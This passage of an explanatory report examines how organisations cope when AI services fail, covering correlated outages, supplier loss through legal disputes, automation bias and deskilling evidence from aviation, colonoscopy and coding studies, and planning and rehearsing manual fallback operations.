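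Those facts make a link between the Grok and Claude outages plausible, but they don't establish one. Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue" and, when Engadget published its report, had not said whether Memphis was involved. An OpenAI spokesperson blamed a "routing error". Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally.

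Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok all turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention extra traffic. The danger is still worth planning for, because thousands of organisations may have chosen the same backup, and each may have tested it when the others weren't using it.

### What outage reports can show

Services that often have trouble will sometimes have it on the same day by coincidence. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises a study by Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, of 3.72 million problem reports from American users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter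 of 2025, 16 in the fourth, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of those 51 and ChatGPT for two.

Claude received almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median, so once it became popular it needed far fewer reports than ChatGPT to cross the threshold. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that Claude was nearly twenty times as unreliable. ChatGPT had four of the five largest days in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but its typical daily count was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier.

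User reports also depend on who notices a problem and reports it, and a silent failure produces few reports of any kind. Reuters' *ChatGPT back up after a brief outage, Downdetector shows* (2026) notes that the number of people affected may differ from the number of reports. The Dubai technology site tbreak (2026) adds that brand searches can inflate the count and that trackers can be slow to show trouble with a single model. During the September outages, Pulsetic's tracker recorded at most 185 user reports an hour for Claude and 11 for ChatGPT, which has many more users.

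Ookla's data show that AI services can depend on the same cloud companies. AI users also noticed the faults in Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025 and in Microsoft's on 29 October. An organisation that buys models from two companies may still have a single point of failure if both companies run them on the same cloud.

### Losing a supplier for legal or political reasons

Unlike an outage, a legal dispute can make a supplier unavailable indefinitely. Anthropic sought assurances from the US government that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026.

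Customers could not easily predict how the dispute would end. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's majority, however, accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

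A defence contractor that has to replace Claude must find every tool that uses the model, including other companies' products where that use isn't visible. It must then rewrite prompts that staff had tuned to Claude and retest everything with the new model. If it has to stop using Claude at once, it can't run the two models side by side during retesting. A contractor that already sends a small share of its work to a second model will have done much of this in advance.

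The second supplier also has to be subject to a different country's laws. Three American companies might use separate data centres and still answer to the same government. A supplier can't switch off a model that an organisation has downloaded to its own computers, although a government can still forbid its use.

### When a backup adds to the danger

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can cause accidents, because they make a system more complicated and create connections that nobody foresaw. One of his examples is the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit. In 1966 a piece of metal that the designers had added late, as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

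In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes similar cases from the history of American nuclear weapons. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base was still there. In January 1968 the bomber crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one of them had produced a nuclear explosion, the simultaneous loss of the radar and its backup might have looked like a Soviet attack.

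Sagan adds that backups change how people behave. Two guards may each assume that the other is watching, and managers who believe they have a safety margin may use it up by taking more risk. An organisation might let an AI agent approve larger payments because a second model checks them, or stop staffing the night shift because it has bought a second chatbot.

Cloud services provide recent examples of Perrow's point. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July to a failure during network maintenance at one of its infrastructure providers. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automated protection against denial-of-service attacks disrupted it again. Two days later, OpenAI made a faulty configuration change. Reversing it restored service, but OpenAI then discovered a separate bug in its deployment system, and users had trouble again.

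Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley have replied that redundancy works well in organisations that take it seriously. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people routinely check one another's work and accidents are rare. Sagan wrote *The Limits of Safety* partly in answer to them, and pointed out that a good safety record can hide near misses.

The beta-factor model gives a rough idea of how strong Perrow and Sagan's effects would have to be to cancel the benefit of a backup. With β at 10 percent, a backup cuts the time without service from 1 percent to 0.108 percent. To cancel that gain, carelessness would have to raise each tool's failure rate from 1 percent to about 6.5 percent, or the switching software would have to cut off a working service nearly 0.9 percent of the time. For outages, an organisation would probably notice either change, so the objection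 is a reason to keep the switch simple and record the failures it causes. The objection is more serious for silent failures. If a clerk stops reading an AI system's letters because a second model has checked them, the organisation has replaced a person with a checker that may share the first model's mistakes, and its records will not show the loss.

### Ways to make a backup independent

Brand names are a poor guide to how much models differ, so an organisation that wants different models should choose them by comparing their mistakes on its own cases. Chen found that gains came from models that fail on different questions, and adding more models did little. Among groups of models of similar quality, the more varied ones did better. A much weaker model may make different mistakes only because it makes so many.

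The backup also needs its own source of data. If both call-sorting tools read the caller's location from the same feed, a fault in the feed can give both the wrong location, however different their models are. An operator can get the location without the feed by asking the caller for the nearest street corner.

For hosting and power, an organisation can ask suppliers which data centres and clouds they use. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (Noam, 2025) recommends spreading work across several clouds and describes how Cloudflare runs its control systems from three data centres in Oregon, each with its own power supplier and network connections. Cloudflare still had a long outage in 2023 when one of the three lost power. According to the company, some services in the other two depended on software that ran only in the one that failed, and it had never tried switching off that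 whole site. This was ordinary software, but an AI system can have the same hidden dependence on a login service or a database.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, recommends a fallback that runs on different infrastructure and that staff have already tried and can start without changing any code. Switching takes minutes if the supplier's address is a setting, but could take half a day if the program has to be changed. Cornelißen considers a model on the organisation's own hardware the most independent choice, and for everyday tasks it needn't be the strongest available. However, a server in the call centre's basement won't help in a power cut unless it has a generator.

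Updates can remove this independence if the main system and its backup install them at the same time. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update, also to ordinary software rather than AI, that crashed Windows computers around the world. Noam reports that Delta Air Lines had to reset more than 40,000 servers by hand. An organisation can protect its backup by updating the main system first and leaving the backup on the old version for a few days, except when the update fixes a dangerous security flaw.

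Simpler software doesn't share a language model's weaknesses. A rule that sends every caller who says "can't breathe" straight to an operator will miss many emergencies, but it won't start behaving differently because a supplier has changed its model. The rule and the model can still fail together if both follow the same bad specification. If the call centre has set both to ignore calls from within 200 metres of a crash, both will ignore a call about a man having a stroke nearby.

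People serving as backups can notice that the specification is wrong, and they can work when every AI supplier is down. Keeping them ready costs more than a second AI subscription. They are also less independent than they seem if they see the AI system's answer before forming their own, or if the instructions and phone numbers they need are stored on the system that failed.

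## How reliance on AI weakens people's ability to take over

To take over from an AI system, people have to notice that it has gone wrong, find out what it was doing, and remember how to do the work. Long reliance on the system can make all three harder. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial plants and aircraft with ordinary automatic controls.

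### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks that are too hard to automate, even if those tasks fit together badly. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that operators used to practise all day. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and may not know whether swings in output come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy control. People take over when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than the routine job required.

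People also recall knowledge best when they use it often, and they retain little from a classroom course without practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for this, but someone responding to an alarm can't do that.

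Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

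Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She draws on earlier studies but doesn't test this conclusion. Later experiments support some parts of the argument better than others.

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose the New Orleans tool sets aside a call from a man having a stroke. If the operator reviewing that decision accepts it because the tool is usually right, that is automation bias. If the tool instead passes the call to an operator halfway through, and the operator doesn't know what the man has already said, that is loss of awareness. If the operator takes the call from the start but has forgotten which questions would reveal a stroke, that is skill loss.

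These problems need different remedies. Practice at questioning callers would help an operator who has forgotten how to do it, but an operator taking over a call still wouldn't know what the caller had told the tool a minute earlier. Automation bias can also affect an expert on the first day with a new system, before any skill has faded.

### Automation bias

Checking takes effort, and when a system is nearly always right, checking rarely changes anything. People therefore check less, and may treat a lack of alerts as evidence that nothing is wrong. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) showed this in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that pointed out events on the instruments, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared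 with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced classified about 82 percent and 46 percent correctly. Even they were therefore much worse at catching the system's errors than their results with correct suggestions would imply.

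### Losing track of what the system is doing

A person making a decision has to work out what the information means, but someone watching a computer decide can see the same information without doing so. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. When the program failed, people who had left the decisions entirely to it took longer to decide for themselves. They had noticed much the same facts as the others but understood the situation less well. People who had kept part of the decision were less affected.

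Drivers need time to recover this awareness when they take over from an automated car. A driver who looks up from a phone still knows how to steer, so most of the delay comes from working out what is happening on the road. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, during which a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 85 metres.

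Some drivers take much longer than average to resume control from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and at 70 miles an hour the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres in that time. Most would presumably hurry in an emergency, but a designer who allows only for the average driver will leave too little time for many others.

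Drivers also need time to drive well after they take control of the car. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. Similarly, an operator who takes over a call may start talking at once but need much longer to understand the case. A call centre that times its handovers should therefore measure both how long operators take to pick up and how long they take to make a sound decision.

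### What airline pilots forget

Pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's claims about skill, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot, which is ordinary software rather than AI. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

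This only partly supports Bainbridge, who expected manual control to deteriorate too. But fine control does seem to depend on practice. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 pilots from one airline fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two groups also flew different aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

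Regulators have found signs of the same problem in normal operations. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that it had found an increase in manual handling errors in flight data, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA had no adequate way of assessing whether pilots were keeping up their manual skills. The FAA therefore couldn't tell how large the problem was, even though autopilots had been routine for decades.

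### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

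Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

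Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be small.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their study's weaknesses and explain that the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists because Poland had suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022.

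The later patients also included more men, who have more adenomas, but they were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. When the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still lower after AI arrived, by 31 percent. But they couldn't adjust for fatigue and had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The detection rate also fell most at the centres that had started highest, perhaps partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

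The study did not include similar centres that had never introduced AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations. If detection rates had also fallen at those centres that winter, AI would be an unlikely cause. Even with AI, the later detection rate was only 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. AI may have only partly made up for either weakened skills or a heavier workload.

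If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost their ability. Three months is little time to forget a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less thoroughly when the software is off.

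It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but the measured decline was mostly in less dangerous growths.

### Replies and later studies

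In the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors might be reallocating their skills. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about each growth. They see this as unsafe only if a hospital doesn't preserve the skills its doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

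A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which doesn't require laboratory results. Six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Of all 13 doctors, six did worse after AI than before, five did better, and two stayed about the same.

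The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the Polish one was wrong. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. AI also hadn't improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect may wear off once AI is gone. The Polish conditions are more relevant to a service planning for an outage, because an outage interrupts people who were using the system the day before.

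Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, provide a closer comparison. They studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also alternated between working with and without it. Over three years, detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered only one centre and that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill.

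The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the Japanese study, doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, AI could make people worse at an important part of the job while they are using it, even if their unaided skills remain intact. However, the study didn't assign patients to rooms at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed.

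Together, these studies don't establish that AI has made experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. But a decline like the one in that study is plausible enough that clinics should measure how well their own doctors perform without AI.

### Newcomers who never acquire the skill

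Experts who lose a skill may get it back with practice, but newcomers who have always worked with AI may never have learned it. Researchers can detect a loss among experts by comparing their work before and after AI arrives. They can't do this for newcomers, so they have to compare them with people who learned without AI.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Anthropic researchers in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task that required them to learn something new. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to check an AI system's work.

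Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin's paper on the trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), reports that engineers who asked the AI to explain things tended to score 65 percent or more, while those who left most of the work to it tended to score below 40 percent. The engineers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after one short task, so it doesn't measure what happens over years of work.

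*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial that varied the design of the AI. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or neither. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those with neither, but 17 percent worse in an exam without AI. The hints prevented this harm. Students with the tutor did 127 percent better in practice than those with neither, but only about as well in the exam.

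AI can also teach people more than ordinary lessons do. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with live classes for 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. Unlike this tutor, most AI systems at work are there to get a job done, and workers don't finish any sooner by understanding the answers.

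The evidence on new doctors is more encouraging than the coding trial. Pedersen and colleagues' seven inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after it was removed. Most of the difference between the first and last figures disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because the doctors with the highest detection rates did a larger share of the final examinations. The doctors therefore showed no clear lasting gain or loss. However, they had many more months of practice by the end, and the improvement this would normally bring could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained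 with AI did better in later independent work than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

An organisation can also lose skills even if nobody forgets anything. If 10 percent of a call centre's operators leave each year, fewer than half of those who worked there before the AI tool arrived will remain after seven years. Their replacements could perform just as well while the tool was working, so the loss might go unnoticed until it stopped. Lenharo describes accountants who had used non-AI software for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. New colleagues who had never done those tasks would not have learned them in the first place.

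### When losing a skill may be acceptable

Some skills stop being useful. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that young doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is a good argument for letting a skill lapse when the new technology can also handle the emergencies that once required it. The argument doesn't apply when the technology itself fails, unless another system can take over.

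The benefits of AI may also outweigh some loss of skill. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a trial in which American veterans' hospitals were randomly assigned to receive the software or go without it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals with the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others, a difference of 4.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that earlier trials might exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group also used AI on other days and might have lost some skill. This is much less of a concern here because the trial compared whole hospitals.

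If AI raises detection by 4.9 points when it works and lowers it by the Polish study's 6 points when it doesn't, software that is available 99 percent of the time still gives an average gain of about 4.8 points. A clinic can also postpone most colonoscopies during an outage. The same average would be much less reassuring for an emergency call centre, which can't postpone its calls and whose operators would have to handle all of them with weaker skills during an outage.

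### Countermeasures that researchers have tested

Briefly handing automated work back to people can improve their attention. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes an experiment in which people in a flight simulation supervised an automated engine monitor while doing other tasks. Those who took over the engine task for ten minutes partway through later caught more of the automation's failures than those who only supervised it. The experiment tested attention within a few sessions, so it doesn't show how much practice people would need to keep a skill for years.

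People also check more after seeing a system fail. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if it were made to fail more often in real work, but an organisation can stage failures in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in a simulated control room (*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, 2008). Participants who had experienced failures in training checked the decision aid's advice more thoroughly, though not completely, and some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

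Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI system's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had some participants make their own decision first, or wait before the suggestion appeared. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked this less. A call centre could have reviewers judge a sample of calls before seeing the tool's decisions, which would also give them some practice.

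The usual proposal for preventing skill loss is regular work without AI. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off practice" and want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Regular practice seems sensible, but nobody has shown how much doctors need to keep their skills. Mori told Lenharo that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

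A clinic would need to track about 820 colonoscopies done without AI before the change, and another 820 after, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. A group of 19 doctors could manage this with 43 each per period, but that is too few to assess any one of them reliably. The clinic could test individual doctors on recordings with known answers, but this wouldn't test whether a doctor would have steered the camera to a growth in the first place.

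## Planning, staffing and rehearsing work without AI

To run a service by hand when its AI system fails, an organisation needs enough people on shift with current skills, information they can still open, such as case files, and tools that work without the AI system. Someone on duty also needs the authority to switch the system off. A continuity plan can describe all of this when little of it exists, and Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls such a fallback "fictional".

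### How a plan can exist only on paper

Shelby gives the example of a financial firm whose chatbot answers customers' first questions. If the chatbot fails, the firm's contact centre can take all the calls, as long as it keeps enough staff. But those staff look underused while the chatbot works, and a manager may cut their number without changing the plan. Even with enough staff, a plan may rely on one expert. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) warns that in a real emergency the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere.

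A headcount also doesn't show whether the staff have the right skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 31.9 percent, so the number of papers per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. Similarly, a benefits office whose AI fails might have plenty of clerks but too few supervisors who can approve a refusal.

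People taking over also need to know what the AI system has already done. If its records are stored on the supplier's computers, staff may be unable to tell which claimants have had a letter. Regularly copying all open cases into a format that any spreadsheet program can read would solve much of this problem.

An organisation may also have discarded the tools it used before AI. Shelby describes a firm that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules, leaving it with no fallback if the model fails. Slater-Robins (2026), in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, adds that recovery now involves prompts, login systems and suppliers' interfaces, some of which an organisation can't restore itself.

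Many organisations don't know how quickly they could stop an AI system. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 56 percent of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt one after a security incident. Another 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour, and 7 percent thought it would take longer. Halting a system may take longer than respondents think. For example, a night supervisor who has to wake a director for permission could easily lose an hour.

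### An office with 10,000 cases a day

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 cases a day. An AI system closes 8,000 of them and passes 2,000 to 50 staff, who each handle 40 in an eight-hour day. If the AI system fails, the staff can work ten hours at the same pace and handle 50 cases each, or 2,500 in total, leaving 7,500 of that day's cases waiting.

If 1,500 of the day's cases are urgent, such as those of families with no money for food, the staff can decide all of them and 1,000 others, but only if they find the urgent cases first. If they took cases in order of arrival, they would reach only about 375 of the urgent ones, and the other 1,125 would wait.

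Sorting by urgency also takes time. The 1,000 less urgent cases would take 200 hours, so staff can spend up to 72 seconds sorting each of the 10,000 cases before sorting cuts into the time needed for the urgent ones. Staff may also have no practice at sorting if the AI system normally does it. If the application form asked whether the applicant has enough money for the week, ordinary software could do most of the sorting, although some people will answer wrongly.

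The minimum service level is the smallest amount and lowest quality of service that can continue during a failure without causing serious harm. For this office, it might mean deciding every urgent case on the day it arrives, with mistakes in no more than a stated share of cases. If the form is used to sort cases, 30 people working long days can meet this level, so the office could manage with 20 of its 50 staff off sick.

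A better AI system can make this plan unworkable. Suppose a new version closes 9,000 cases a day, and the office cuts its staff to 25, who can comfortably handle the remaining 1,000. If the system fails, 25 people working long days can decide 1,250 cases, which leaves 250 urgent ones waiting each day. Managers would not see this risk in the office's usual measures of cost and speed, which would all have improved.

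### The longest interruption the office can tolerate

After three days without AI, the office with 50 staff has a backlog of 22,500 cases. When the AI system returns, the staff handle their usual 2,000 cases a day and, if they keep working long days, can clear another 500 from the backlog. Clearing it all takes 45 working days, or 15 for each day of the failure. If the office has promised everyone a decision within 30 working days, it can therefore tolerate an interruption of at most two days.

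The office could tolerate a longer interruption if the AI system helped to clear the backlog. Suppose the system can run faster than usual and still passes a fifth of the cases to people. Staff would then have to handle 4,500 of the 22,500 cases in the backlog, which would take them nine days instead of 45. The longest tolerable interruption would rise from two days to ten, though staff would be exhausted by the end of it. But after a silent failure, the office might not trust the system with the backlog, and staff would also have to recheck its earlier decisions.

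The backlog from even a short outage can take days to clear. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) puts Grok's outage on 3 September at about three and a half hours. If an AI system that handles 1,000 cases an hour failed for that long during an eight-hour working day, 3,500 cases would be left undone. Staff who could handle 500 extra cases a day would need seven days to catch up.

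Shelby recommends setting a limit on errors as well as downtime, so that a silent failure also counts as an interruption. The benefits office could include a maximum error rate in its minimum service level.

An organisation should treat the minimum service level as a pass-or-fail test, because an overall score can hide a missing fallback. *When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes a scoring system for deciding which jobs to automate. In one example, a lender has no manual fallback for approving loans and can leave the job undone for at most 24 hours. The system averages this with other weaknesses, such as the number of other systems that depend on the job, and gets a resilience score of 0.61, below the 0.70 at which this score alone would count against full automation. The system still keeps people involved in the job, but because of its regulatory risk rather than the missing fallback.

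### Ways to rehearse

The cheapest rehearsal is a discussion exercise. Someone tells staff that the AI system stopped at nine on Monday morning and asks what each of them would do. Within an hour they may discover that two managers each expected the other to make the decision, or that the supplier's emergency number is out of date. But they can't learn from a discussion how many cases they would get through without the system.

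The office can measure this by planning to do some work without AI. It could send one case in 20, or 500 a day, to staff without any AI involvement. Staff would have received about 100 of those anyway, so the extra work is 400 cases, which they can absorb on long days. This would keep them in practice and show how fast and accurately they work unaided. An occasional full morning without AI would also test the sorting, the phone lines and the supervisors.

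Staff prepare for an announced drill, so it can't show how they would cope with a surprise. An unannounced drill can show whether the night shift knows where the instructions are. It can also hurt people if it goes wrong, so a service should hold announced drills first, run the unannounced one at a quiet time, and appoint someone who can end it immediately.

Large internet companies break their own systems on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of the company's servers at random, usually in working hours so that engineers are there to repair whatever breaks. Google has held regular exercises since 2006 in which teams disable real systems to test both the technology and the people who must respond. These practices began with ordinary software but suit AI outages well, since an organisation can block its connection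 to a supplier for ten minutes and see whether the backup starts. But the companies that use fault injection have spare servers and can usually undo the damage quickly. An office that deliberately sent out wrong benefit decisions couldn't quickly undo the harm, so it should inject silent faults only into test cases or into outputs that someone will stop before they are sent.

Planted errors can reveal automation bias, and they can also show how well staff find mistakes without an automated checker. Gan and Gan would also count false alarms, because otherwise someone who rejected every case would get full marks. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can distinguish a large shortage of skill from an adequate level, but it is too imprecise to detect a small decline between tests.

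### How much practice staff need

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who works fewer shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Reactor operators also pass an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

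Seven shifts a quarter is about a ninth of full-time work. *The Institutional Window* (2026) estimates that people must work a far larger share of cases themselves to keep the skill to work without AI, ranging from 75 percent for software developers and auditors to 92 percent for radiologists. In its mathematical model, people lose skill on the cases they leave to the AI system and gain it on the cases they work themselves, but the gain is proportional to how often the AI fails. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share of cases equal to γ/(φπ + γ), where γ is the rate of loss, φ is the rate of learning and π is how often the AI fails. This share rises as the AI becomes more reliable.

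If those estimates were right, an organisation that kept its staff fully skilled would save little work by using AI. But that result assumes that people learn from the AI's failures. They can also learn from any case where someone tells them the right answer, and a trainer can choose the most instructive cases. The regulators' figures don't show how much practice is enough either, because operators could work the required shifts and still lose skill. An office would have to test its own staff at different levels of practice to find out how much they need.

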